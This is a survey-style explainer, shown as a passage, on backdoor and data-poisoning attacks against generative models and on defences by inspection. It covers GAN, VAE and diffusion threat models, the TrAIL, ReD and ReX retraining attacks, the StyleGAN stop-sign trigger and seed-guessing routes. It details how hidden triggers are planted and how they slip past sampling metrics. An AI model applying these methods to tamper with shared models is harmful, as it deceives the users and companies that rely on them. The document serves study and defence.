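# Defending deep generative models against backdoor and data-poisoning attacks

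## What does it mean to poison or backdoor a generative model?

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sound or text resembling the examples it learned from. In a data-poisoning or backdoor attack, someone who controls part of the training data, the training run or the finished weights (the numbers a network learns in training) corrupts the model so that it produces a chosen output when a hidden signal appears, or so that its ordinary output gets worse. Defences aim to keep the corruption out during training, or to find and remove it afterwards.

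StyleGAN, for example, is a public model that generates photorealistic portraits, 1024 pixels square, of people who do not exist. Training it takes more than 41 days on one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor, so most people who want such a model will download one, perhaps from a public site that hosts trained models (a "model zoo"). Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, altered a copy so that one secret input, a list of 512 numbers, produced a picture of a stop sign. The alteration took less than a day on the same kind of processor. On ordinary inputs the altered model still produced faces, and across 10,000 samples its pixel values differed from the original's by just over 2% on average. Someone who downloaded this copy and looked through its faces would have had little reason to suspect anything, and a malicious attacker could have chosen a more harmful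 image than a stop sign.

### Generators and latent vectors

A generator is a function $G$ that turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into a sample $G(z)$, such as a picture. Whoever runs the model draws each $z$ from a fixed distribution, usually a standard normal one, in which every number varies independently around zero. The function is normally deterministic, so the same vector always gives the same picture. An attacker can therefore hide a picture that the generator produces only when given one particular vector.

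StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. It trains two networks together. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that the image came from the real data. The generator's weights move in whatever direction raises that probability for its own samples. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does. The objective is

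$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_{\text{sample}}}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images and $P_{\text{sample}}$ the distribution of latent vectors. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images high scores, and the second when it gives generated images low ones. Training alternates between steps on $D$ that raise the sum and steps on $G$ that lower the second term.

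Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with networks of unlimited capacity, the GAN game has a single optimum, at which the generator's samples follow the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Real networks have no such guarantee. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the objective is nonconvex in the generator's weights and nonconcave in the discriminator's, so the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold. Even a GAN that no one has tampered with therefore produces some bad samples, so a defender cannot treat every odd image as evidence of an attack.

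The averages in the objective matter even more for backdoors, because a single vector out of a continuum contributes nothing to an average over $z$. The generator could map that vector to a face, a stop sign or static without changing the objective's value.

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, arrives at a generator by another route. One network, the encoder, compresses a training image $x$ into a distribution $Q(z|x)$ over latent vectors, and a second, the decoder, rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that distribution. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, give the loss as

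$$-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(z|x)}[\log P(x|z)] + \mathrm{KL}(Q(z|x) \,\|\, P(z))$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), pulls the encoder's output towards the standard distribution $P(z)$, so that a vector drawn at random from $P(z)$ also decodes into something plausible. After training, the decoder can serve as the generator without the encoder, just as a GAN's generator can be used without its discriminator, so an attacker can treat the decoder as another $G$.

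### Diffusion models and text-to-image models

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, set out the standard version. During training, the developer takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a step $t$ and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

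The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, until almost nothing of the image remains at the last step $T$. A network called the denoiser takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and predicts $\epsilon$, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the user draws pure noise $x_T$ and uses the denoiser to remove the noise step by step. An influential early model needed 1,000 steps, but later samplers skip many of them.

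A diffusion model's starting noise plays much the same role as a GAN's latent vector. However, many samplers also add a little fresh randomness at each step, so the same starting noise can produce different images. An attacker who wants a reliable result therefore has to corrupt the denoising steps as well as the starting noise, usually by training the model on a second, shifted noise process alongside the ordinary one.

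Text-to-image models add a prompt. The design behind Stable Diffusion, the open model that much of the security research attacks, comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They first trained an autoencoder to compress images, and then ran the diffusion process on the compressed version, which costs far less computation. Three other parts will recur. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). The denoiser, in this design a network shape known as a U-Net, removes the noise. Cross-attention layers inside the denoiser connect the two, by computing

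$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the partly denoised image and has one row for each location, $K$ and $V$ come from the encoded prompt and have one row for each token, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The softmax turns each location's row into weights that add up to one. With the prompt "a dog on a beach", locations where the dog is taking shape should put much of their weight on "dog". Collecting a single token's weights over all locations gives a rough map of where that token influences the picture, and several defences use these maps.

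An attacker can tamper with any of these parts. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, lists published attacks on the starting noise, the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the image–caption pairs in the training set. The text encoder is comparatively small to retrain, with 123 million parameters in Stable Diffusion against about 860 million in the U-Net, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes how two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, replace the U-Net with a transformer that handles text tokens and image tokens with separate sets of weights. A defence built around the older cross-attention layers will probably need rework for these models.

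### Poisoning, backdoors and attacks on a clean model

The literature uses "poisoning" and "backdoor" loosely, and much of the confusion goes away if one separates the method of attack from its effect on the model. Data poisoning is a method in which the attacker adds or changes training examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in the model that appears only in response to a particular input signal, the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data or by editing the weights directly, as in the StyleGAN case. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the editing of weights "model poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

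Poisoning without a trigger changes the model's output for every user. Suppose someone slips 1,000 pictures of stop signs into a set of 99,000 portraits. A generator that learns this mixture faithfully will produce a stop sign about once in every hundred samples. The share of unwanted examples, here 1%, is the contamination fraction. The attacker may want to plant content, skew the output against some group, or just lower quality. A defender can in principle see the damage by sampling from the model, but methods that reconstruct triggers don't help because there is no trigger.

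An attacker can manipulate the inputs of a clean model without tampering with the model itself. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, trained ordinary GANs and then searched for latent vectors that would make them produce images from outside their training data. The search starts at a random vector and uses the generator's gradients to adjust it until the output $G(z)$ is close to the target image. A penalty keeps the vector's statistics, such as its mean and variance, near those of a genuine random draw. GANs trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, reproduced recognisable versions of images from five other datasets. Longer latent vectors made the attack more accurate, with the average squared error falling from 0.0106 for vectors of 100 numbers to 0.0037 for vectors of 512. The crafted vectors all passed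 the statistical tests that an operator might run on incoming vectors, except in one configuration, where 99% passed.

Clean generators can also produce strange images, so a defender who finds a vector that yields one has not proved that anyone planted a backdoor. A backdoor lets the attacker choose the vector and the image in advance, whereas an attacker using a clean model has to search for a suitable vector and accept whatever approximation the generator allows. Cleaning the weights may remove a backdoor, but it offers no obvious protection against someone who searches a clean model's input space.

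### The formal threat model

Rawat and colleagues use four probability distributions to describe a backdoor attack, two over latent vectors and two over outputs. In the stop-sign case, they are:

| | Latent vectors | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | $P_{\text{sample}}$: random draws from a normal distribution | $P_{\text{data}}$: portraits |
| Attack | $P_{\text{trigger}}$: the one secret vector | $P_{\text{target}}$: the stop sign |

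The attacker wants a corrupted generator $G^*$ that achieves both fidelity and stealth. Fidelity means that when $z$ is drawn from $P_{\text{trigger}}$, the output $G^*(z)$ follows $P_{\text{target}}$. Stealth means that the output still follows $P_{\text{data}}$ on ordinary inputs, which are drawn from $P_{\text{sample}}$. The attacker chooses $P_{\text{trigger}}$ and $P_{\text{target}}$, and neither has to be a single point, so many different triggers can produce one image or a range of images.

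Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions that any such attack must satisfy. First, the attacker needs at least as many possible triggers as possible targets, because a function cannot send one input to two outputs. Second, if targets and clean data do not overlap, the triggers must have probability zero under ordinary sampling, or the attack is not stealthy.

A toy generator shows why. Suppose it takes the roll of a fair die as input and outputs one of six portraits. An attacker changes it so that a roll of 6 gives the stop sign. One ordinary sample in six is then a stop sign, although the clean data contain none, so the output no longer follows the clean distribution. A die with a million sides would only make the stop sign rarer. The attacker can avoid this problem by using an input that the die never shows, such as 7, but then has to supply that input directly. Alternatively, suppose the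 input is a real number that the user draws uniformly between 0 and 1, and the trigger is exactly 0.5. This trigger is a legitimate input, but the chance of drawing it is zero, as it is for any single number. The secret vector in the StyleGAN attack is a trigger of this kind. It was drawn from the normal distribution itself and looks like any other latent vector.

On a real computer, the probability of drawing the trigger by chance is only approximately zero. Machines store numbers with finite precision, and a neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so vectors very near the trigger also produce something other than a proper portrait. How well the backdoor stays hidden therefore depends on how likely ordinary sampling is to land on or near the trigger.

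If ordinary sampling almost never produces the trigger, someone has to supply it. That could be an insider, or a user of a service that accepts latent vectors from outside. Rawat and colleagues also describe a less direct route through the random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its "random" numbers. Because the same seed always gives the same sequence, an attacker can publish the model with sample code that fixes the seed, and use as the trigger a vector that the code will draw.

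They also argue that a backdoor does damage even if no one ever triggers it. A compliance officer who learned that the company's model could produce illegal images would shut it down, and a company that had trained other models on its output might have to show that no planted samples had got into their training data. They expect companies to behave this way but give no actual case, so this argument is weaker than the one about the seed route, which is a concrete mechanism.

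The proposition also helps with prompts, though less neatly, because the ordinary inputs of a text-to-image model are whatever people type, and hardly any string has a probability of exactly zero. A rare word or an odd character comes close. The attacker can also avoid the condition by choosing targets that overlap with clean data. Truong and colleagues give the example of a model that produces Starbucks imagery whenever the prompt contains the word "coffee". Users would trigger that backdoor constantly, and each picture would still pass for a reasonable picture of coffee. Rawat and colleagues mention a less noticeable case, a generator of anonymised records whose targets contain real personal data. A defender who looks for outlandish outputs may find none when the targets overlap in this way.

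### Attackers and defenders by access

An attacker who only contributes data has the least control. They can put images and captions where a developer will collect them, but they cannot control the loss function or how long training lasts. This attack is possible because developers train large diffusion models on material from many open sources. NIST also distinguishes between attackers who control the labels of their poisoned examples and those who do not. In a text-to-image training set, the closest thing to a label is the caption.

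An attacker who runs the training, for instance as a contractor, can change the objective to reward the model for producing the target when the trigger appears. This takes training data, computing power and skill. Altering published weights takes fewer resources, because the attacker starts from a model that already works and may need none of the original data. The attacker can then put the altered model on a public site under an open licence. An attacker who controls the source code, which NIST lists as a separate capability, can also tamper with the random number generator.

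Defenders also differ in how much of the model they can see. A white-box defender can examine the model's weights and internal activity, while a black-box defender sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer of an online service does. Rawat and colleagues assume a white-box defender because a black-box defender cannot detect some attacks. For example, a dishonest supplier with a hidden copy of the model can add a switch that sends the trigger to a second generator and every other input to the clean one. This achieves both of the attacker's aims perfectly. The defender can find the switch by inspecting the network's structure, but not by sampling its outputs, however many they sample. According to *BlackMirror*, most defences for text-to-image models also assume white-box access, so people who use a model through someone else's website can't use them.

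The other question is whether the defender has clean data, meaning examples known to be free of poison. The defender can use clean data to retrain the model or as a standard of comparison. In Rawat and colleagues' threat model, the defender may have some of the training data and some idea of what the target looks like, but knows nothing about the trigger and cannot train a replacement from scratch. This last restriction is realistic because someone who could train a StyleGAN would have less reason to download one.

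### The measures

When the target is a single image, target distortion measures fidelity directly. It is the squared difference between the target and the corrupted model's output on the trigger, summed over the pixels: $\|G^*(z_{\text{trigger}}) - x_{\text{target}}\|^2$. Lower is better for the attacker. The sum grows with the number of pixels, so values for images of different sizes are not comparable.

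Expected distortion measures an attack's stealth as the average squared difference between the corrupted and clean models' outputs on the same ordinary latent vectors, $\mathbb{E}[\|G^*(Z) - G(Z)\|^2]$ with $Z$ drawn from $P_{\text{sample}}$. It is zero when the attack leaves the outputs on these vectors unchanged. Calculating it requires the clean model, which the researcher staging the attack has but the victim usually doesn't.

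The more common measure of stealth is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One passes the real images and a large number of generated ones (they used 50,000) through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and records the activity of a late layer. Each set of images then has a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$ in that layer, and the distance between the two sets is

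$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where the subscript $w$ marks the real images and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. To check that the measure responded to unwanted content, Heusel and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% and 75% of a set of celebrity faces with unrelated photographs, and the FID rose at every step. Those are heavy doses, far above what a careful poisoner would use. Against a backdoor with a single trigger vector the FID is no help to a defender, because 50,000 random draws will not include the trigger. An unchanged FID is a success for the attacker and says almost nothing about whether a model is clean.

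Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the target. The measured rate depends on who or what judges the outputs. If the target is a fixed image, it is enough to check whether the output's distance from that image is below a threshold. If the target is a category, such as a cat wherever the prompt asked for a dog, researchers often use a classifier, and its errors affect the measured rate.

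AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector's suspicion scores separate triggered inputs from clean ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't account for how rare triggers are in practice. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of clean ones. It would have a high AUROC but raise about a hundred false alarms for every trigger it caught.

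## How is a backdoor put into a GAN?

The obvious way to make a generator produce stop signs is to put stop signs in its training data. Rawat and colleagues tried this kind of poisoning before designing more sophisticated attacks. The generator reproduced the target reasonably well only when target images made up at least 10% of the training set, and at that level its ordinary output was worse and training was unstable.

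Even if training had gone smoothly, the attacker would not have had a trigger. The discriminator receives only an image, not the latent vector that produced it, so its feedback can push the generator to make stop signs about as often as they occur in the data but can't control which vectors produce them. At a contamination fraction of 10%, anyone who looked through a few dozen samples would almost certainly find a stop sign. A smaller fraction would be harder to notice, but GANs tend to leave out rare kinds of image, which is probably why smaller fractions failed.

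### Poisoned pairs: a predecessor from 2019

An attacker can use poisoned data to plant a backdoor in a model whose input is an image or a sentence. Each training example pairs an input with the correct output, so the attacker can put the trigger in the input and the target in the output. Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019) did this to models that a self-driving car might use, in *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving* (a version is also titled *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*). They wanted one model, which removes raindrops from camera images, to also turn red traffic lights green, but only when a certain cartoon pattern was in view.

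Ding and colleagues altered 6.25% of the training pairs for a model that removes raindrops from images. In half of these pairs, the input showed a red light with a pattern next to it and the output showed a green light. In the other half, the light had no pattern and stayed red, so that the model would learn to depend on the pattern. The poisoned model removed raindrops almost as well as a clean one, scoring 1.56% lower on a standard measure of image quality. The researchers measured how much closer the altered lights came to the target image, but not how often a light changed, so the attack's reliability is hard to judge. They also poisoned a translation model so that it rendered "trillion" as the German for "millions" whenever the number before it was 2.

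The rain-removal network trains against a discriminator, so in a broad sense it was already a backdoored GAN, but it does not turn random latent vectors into samples. A generator that does so has no stored inputs to poison, because the training program draws new latent vectors as it runs. To make a particular vector produce a chosen target, the attacker has to control the training or edit the weights.

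### Two discriminators

Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020), in *BAAAN*, assumed an attacker who runs the training. They presented their attack as the first on GANs, which is fair if one means GANs that start from random vectors. Their method adds a second discriminator. The first, $D$, compares the generator's ordinary samples with clean data, as usual. The second, $D_{bd}$, compares samples made from triggered vectors with target data. The generator is rewarded equally for fooling each of them, by maximising

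$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(z))] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\log D_{bd}(G(z_{bd}))]$$

where $z_{bd}$ is a latent vector that carries the trigger. Triggered and ordinary vectors now receive separate feedback, which plain poisoning could not provide. The trigger itself is simple: the last number in the vector is −100. Numbers from a standard normal distribution rarely fall outside ±4, so a user would never draw this one by accident. An operator could also block it with a simple range check.

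The backdoored GANs reached an FID of 4.4 on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), 8.7 on CIFAR10 and 5.5 on CelebA (a set of celebrity faces). The MNIST score is 0.8% worse than a clean GAN's, while the CIFAR10 and CelebA scores are 1.25% and 2.2% better. Nothing in the method should improve the ordinary output, so these small gains are probably variation between training runs.

The targets in these tests were subsets of the clean data, such as the digits 0 to 4 or female faces, so the generator did not have to learn any new kind of image. Salem and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which a CIFAR10 model had to produce handwritten digits when triggered. The FID of its ordinary images was 1.6% worse than a clean model's, and the FID of its digits was 3.4% worse than a clean GAN's. When the target was a single fixed image, the generator reproduced it with almost no error.

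To use BAAAN, an attacker needs everything an honest developer needs, including the full training set, and must also keep a GAN with two discriminators stable. The method therefore cannot be used to corrupt a StyleGAN that someone else has already trained. It also does not carry over directly to variational autoencoders, which have no discriminator.

### A switch in front of a clean generator

The computation bypass, the hidden switch described in the previous section, takes far less work. It joins a finished generator $G$ to a second one, $G_{\text{target}}$, that makes the target:

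$$G^*(z) = \begin{cases} G_{\text{target}}(z) & \text{if } z \text{ is a trigger} \\ G(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker does not need any of the original training data. If the target is a single picture, $G_{\text{target}}$ can be a stored copy of it.

Anyone who inspects the network can find the switch, so Rawat and colleagues looked for ways to get the same behaviour from a network with a more ordinary structure.

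### One loss with two terms

Their three attacks all train the corrupted generator on a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}}$$

The fidelity term is the average squared difference between the output on a trigger and the target the attacker assigned to it. With one trigger and one target, it is the target distortion from the previous section. The stealth term penalises changes to ordinary output. Raising the constant $\lambda$ brings the output on a trigger closer to its target but allows larger changes to ordinary output. The attacks differ in their stealth term and in which weights they train.

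TrAIL (training with adversarial loss) trains a generator from scratch. Its stealth term is the loss an honest developer would use, which for a GAN is the generator's usual loss against the discriminator. The attacker needs the training data and the skill to train such a model. Unlike BAAAN, TrAIL also works on a variational autoencoder, because the fidelity term can be added to any training loss.

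ReD (retraining with distillation) starts from a finished generator $G$ and trains a copy of it, $G^*$. The stealth term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|G^*(Z) - G(Z)\|^2\big]$$

with $Z$ drawn in the ordinary way. This is the expected distortion, used here as a training objective. The attacker draws random vectors, runs them through the original model and trains the copy to give the same pictures. The original model thus supplies all the training examples, and the attacker never needs the data it learned from. The attacker can also confine the changes to a few layers, which leaves less for an inspector to find.

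ReX (retraining with expansion) uses the same loss but leaves every original weight alone. The attacker adds new units to several consecutive layers and trains only those. Within the expanded layers, the old and new units do not feed into each other. They meet again at the last expanded layer, whose input to the activation function is

$$W h + W^* h^* + b$$

Here $h$ and $h^*$ are the activities of the old and new units, $W$ and $W^*$ are their weights, and $b$ is the original bias. If $W^* h^*$ is close to zero for ordinary vectors, the model behaves almost exactly as before. On the trigger, $W^* h^*$ must be large enough to change the output from a face to a stop sign. ReX is in effect a bypass hidden inside ordinary layers. The separation between old and new units leaves blocks of zeros in the weight matrices, which can expose the backdoor.

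| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| BAAAN | Training data, control of GAN training | Everything, from scratch |
| Bypass | A finished generator | Adds a switch and a second path |
| TrAIL | Training data, a standard loss and architecture | Everything, from scratch |
| ReD | A finished generator | Some or all existing weights |
| ReX | A finished generator | Adds units, keeps existing weights |

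ReD and ReX are the more worrying in practice, because public model zoos supply the one thing they require.

### Results on small models

Rawat and colleagues first tested the attacks on DCGANs, an early convolutional GAN design, and on a small variational autoencoder. All had latent vectors of 100 numbers. The target was a cartoon devil's face, chosen because it looks nothing like the training images, and the results average over five randomly drawn triggers. The FIDs on ordinary output were:

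| | GAN, MNIST | GAN, CIFAR10 | VAE, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.7 | 51.4 | 35.8 |
| BAAAN | 9.7 | 54.3 | not applicable |
| TrAIL | 7.9 | 53.6 | 36.4 |
| ReD | 7.0 | 51.5 | 36.5 |
| ReX | 7.0 | 51.6 | 35.8 |

ReD and ReX barely changed the FID on CIFAR10, and both reproduced the devil's face with a target distortion of about 0.003. The closest of a million samples from the clean model had a distortion of 1,078. TrAIL and BAAAN were less exact, with distortions of 2.3 and 1.0, but their images still closely resembled the target.

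An FID above 50 on CIFAR10 is poor. Salem and colleagues' GAN, a later design, reached 8.7 on the same data. An unchanged FID is weaker evidence here than it would be for a good generator. The expected distortion is more convincing because it compares the corrupted model with the clean one image by image. On CIFAR10, the distortion was 0.0028 for ReX and 1.3 for ReD, summed over the 3,072 values in each image.

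The attacks needed little tuning, since any $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 worked. Rawat and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of the GANs, which have more than 2.3 million parameters. But the attacks also succeeded on the autoencoder, which has only 195,000.

The choice of trigger mattered much more for TrAIL than for ReD and ReX. When the trigger was a vector of 100 zeros, TrAIL ruined the MNIST model, raising its FID to 277.5. On CIFAR10, the same trigger gave a target distortion of 257, so the attack failed. ReD and ReX worked with that trigger and also with a vector whose entries were all 100, a value that ordinary sampling would never produce.

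An attacker can also plant many targets. In one experiment, the triggers were vectors whose first 50 numbers were zero and whose last 50 were random, and the targets were pictures of clothing on a white background. Rawat and colleagues trained a separate GAN to generate these pictures and used its outputs as the targets in the fidelity term. That GAN had an FID of 0.4 on the clothing images, while the corrupted digit generator had 1.0 after ReD and 3.7 after ReX, so ReD produced better clothing images than ReX. But ReD also changed the ordinary digits far more, with an expected distortion of 17.3 against 0.9 for ReX.

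### WaveGAN and StyleGAN

WaveGAN generates raw audio, one second at a time, as a list of 16,384 numbers. Rawat and colleagues took a version trained on Bach piano music and made it play a drum sound in response to any of ten secret vectors. Their first attempts failed because the model passes its output through a wide filter, which weakened the gradients that training relies on. They then worked out what the drum sound would have to be before the filter and trained the model to produce that instead. With this change, ReD and ReX reproduced the drum about equally well. The expected distortion of the piano music was 1.4 for ReX but 3,028.9 for ReD, which suggests that ReD changed the ordinary output considerably and that only ReX is stealthy on this model.

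The StyleGAN attack relied on how the model's two parts connect. A mapping network turns the latent vector into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers, and a synthesis network uses that vector to draw the face. The synthesis network takes in the vector at 18 points, which normally receive identical copies. Setting the 18 copies independently gives the network 9,216 input numbers instead of 512 and lets it draw many things besides faces.

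Rawat and colleagues first searched for 9,216 numbers that made the synthesis network draw a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a trained layer of 512 inputs and 9,216 outputs. This layer approximately reproduces the 18 identical copies for an ordinary vector, but outputs the stop-sign numbers for the trigger. They did not change the synthesis network, which could already draw the stop sign from those numbers.

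The new layer added 4.7 million parameters to the model's 26.2 million, an increase of about 18%. The search and the training together took less than a day of computing time. The stop sign had visible flaws in the middle and along the bottom edge, nearly all of which came from the initial search. The demonstration covers only one target and one trigger, so it shows that the attack is possible on a large model but not how often it would succeed.

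### How someone would reach the trigger

A planted vector takes effect only when someone feeds it to the generator. An insider can do this directly, and outsiders may be able to do it through a web service. Pasquini and colleagues pointed out that many GAN applications let users influence the generator's input, and that some run the generator on the user's own machine to reduce the server's load. If the service stores and shares the generated images, an attacker can use it to publish offensive ones under the service owner's name.

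An attacker can sometimes trigger a backdoor by controlling only part of the generator's input. For the BAAAN backdoor, the attacker sets one number and can leave the rest random. The clothing backdoor requires control of 50 of the 100 input numbers.

An attacker who cannot control the vector may still know or guess the random seed. They can know it by publishing sample code that fixes it, as the previous section described. How well guessing would work depends on how many seeds the software uses, and the number is sometimes small. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) examined popular tools for running diffusion models. Some, including the reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5, picked their seed from only 100,000 possibilities. Others used a random number generator in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, that ignores everything beyond the first 32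 bits of the seed, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities.

These tools run diffusion models, but the arithmetic would be the same for a GAN. Suppose a tool picks one of 100,000 seeds at random for each image, and the attacker's trigger is the vector produced by one of those seeds. Each image then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the target, so a service that made a million images would produce the target about ten times without any help from the attacker. With 4.3 billion seeds, the chance of the target appearing at all in a million images is about 1 in 4,300. A trigger with a theoretical probability of zero can therefore appear by chance in software that uses too few seeds. A small seed range also helps the defender, who could generate all 100,000 images and inspect them.

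Mächtle and colleagues also recovered the seeds for about 95% of a sample of images from CivitAI, a site for sharing generated pictures, taking 140 minutes per seed. They compared each candidate seed's noise with the finished image. This works because a diffusion model's starting noise has the same dimensions as the compressed image and leaves traces in it. A GAN's latent vector does not resemble the picture in this way, so the method would not work directly on GANs.

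### Does the mere possibility do harm?

In the remaining case, the attacker neither controls the vector nor knows the seed. The threat then depends on Rawat and colleagues' argument that a company would shut down any model it knew could produce an illegal image.

Taken literally, this standard would rule out many clean models. Pasquini and colleagues had already steered untampered GANs into producing images unlike anything in their training data. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that diffusion models that add no randomness after the starting noise can produce essentially any image given the right input, however they were trained.

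The argument is mainly about a common building block, $g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$, where LN rescales its input to a fixed size and $f$ is any continuous function. Because $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ is bounded, $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some size $M$. For any desired output $y$, the map from $x$ to $y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ therefore sends a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some $x$ satisfies $x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, which means $g(x) = y$.

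Jiang and Haghtalab stress that the theorem does not provide a practical way to find the input. The input may also look nothing like ordinary noise. The theorem requires the input and output to have the same number of dimensions, but StyleGAN turns 512 numbers into about three million, so it cannot produce every image exactly.

A backdoored model reproduces the target image more accurately than a clean one, and the attacker knows which input vector produces it. When Rawat and colleagues searched the clean CIFAR10 model for the devil's face, the best match they found had a distortion of 263, while the ReD model contained a near-perfect copy. The attacker could wait until a company had built a product on the model and then publish the vector, and anyone with a copy of the model could confirm the result. This would embarrass the company even if it had never generated the image itself. This version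 of the argument is persuasive, but the harm comes from the disclosure, so a backdoor that nobody discovers or triggers does the company no harm.

The argument is weaker for companies that use a generator to make training data for other models and worry that the data contains a planted image. The better the attack is hidden from ordinary sampling, the less likely the data is to contain one. A company that kept its random seeds could also regenerate the data and check.

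An attacker who controls the generation step can plant a backdoor deliberately. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers trained partly on images made with Stable Diffusion. The attacker takes a compressed, partly noised version of a real image, alters it with a fixed pattern and lets the model finish the image. The attacker designs the pattern with the help of a stand-in classifier, so that the pattern becomes closely tied to one class. The attacker applies the pattern to a chosen share of the generated images, and a victim who trains on them gets a backdoored classifier. Because the images themselves contain the poison, the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's seed or supply a latent vector.

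## Can inspection find a backdoor in a GAN, and can it be removed?

A company that suspects a backdoor in a generator it downloaded doesn't know the trigger, but it has the whole model and can draw as many samples as it wants. Rawat and colleagues propose four kinds of inspection. The defender can examine the architecture and weights, monitor the neurons and gradients while the model runs, look through many random outputs, or search for a latent vector that produces a suspicious output. On small models, each attack in the previous section was exposed by at least one of these methods. But the latent-vector search, which caught most of them, started with a copy of the hidden image, which a real defender would rarely have.

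### Examining the architecture and weights

Static inspection means studying the model without running it. It easily finds the computation bypass, and it can find ReX by the blocks of zeros that separate the new units from the old. Where one expanded layer feeds another, the weight matrix can have the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} W & 0 \\ 0 & W^* \end{pmatrix}$$

where $W$ holds the original weights and $W^*$ the new ones. Rawat and colleagues doubled the size of every internal layer, so about half of each such matrix was zero. Ordinary training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, let alone half of them in two neat blocks. This pattern gave ReX away in the experiments on digits, clothing and CIFAR10 photographs.

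The zero blocks appear only in layers between the first and last expanded ones. The StyleGAN attack replaced a single layer, so it produced no zero blocks, and the new weights looked normal. Rawat and colleagues also thought that making the model about 18% larger would not immediately arouse suspicion.

That seems too pessimistic for a well-known model. StyleGAN's published design has a copying step with no weights at this point, so a layer-by-layer comparison would reveal the change. The defender could also feed in an ordinary vector and compare the 18 copies, which should be identical in the standard design but are only approximately identical in the altered one. Both checks need a trustworthy description of the original, which may not exist for an obscure model.

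The other static signs are weaker. A trigger made of extreme values, such as a hundred entries of 100, may leave unusually large biases in the early layers. An attacker may have inserted layers that disrupt gradients, such as a logarithm and an exponential that cancel out, to hinder the search described below. A model may also be suspiciously large for its task, but no standard size has been agreed. In these experiments, the clean GAN had more than ten times as many parameters as the clean autoencoder, although both generated handwritten digits.

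ReD shows none of the structural signs, and a defender without the original weights has little to compare.

### Monitoring the neurons and gradients

A backdoor that responds only to its trigger may depend on neurons that are otherwise inactive. In dynamic inspection, the defender looks for these "sleeper" neurons by running many ordinary vectors through the model. The defender also computes gradients on many samples, since vanishing, exploding or erratic gradients may mean that someone has tried to block a search. Finally, the defender makes small random changes to the weights or inputs. If the output changes far more than it should, the model may have overfitted to a special input.

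Rawat and colleagues support these checks mainly by reasoning, but they measured the output inspections numerically. Sleeper neurons are an ambiguous sign of a backdoor because large generators have spare capacity. In the pruning experiment described below, the researchers switched off half the activations in one layer and the digits hardly changed. ReX can also work without silent neurons, since its new units may be active on ordinary vectors as long as their combined contribution, $W^*h^*$, is close to zero. A defender would therefore do better to measure what each group of units adds to the next layer than to look for inactive units.

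### Why a backdoor must leak, and why sampling still misses it

The simplest way to inspect a GAN's outputs is to generate many of them from random vectors and look at them. A defender with some idea of the attacker's target can rank the outputs by their similarity to it. A defender with training data can look for outputs that resemble no training example. A defender with neither can cluster the outputs and inspect those furthest from their nearest cluster centre.

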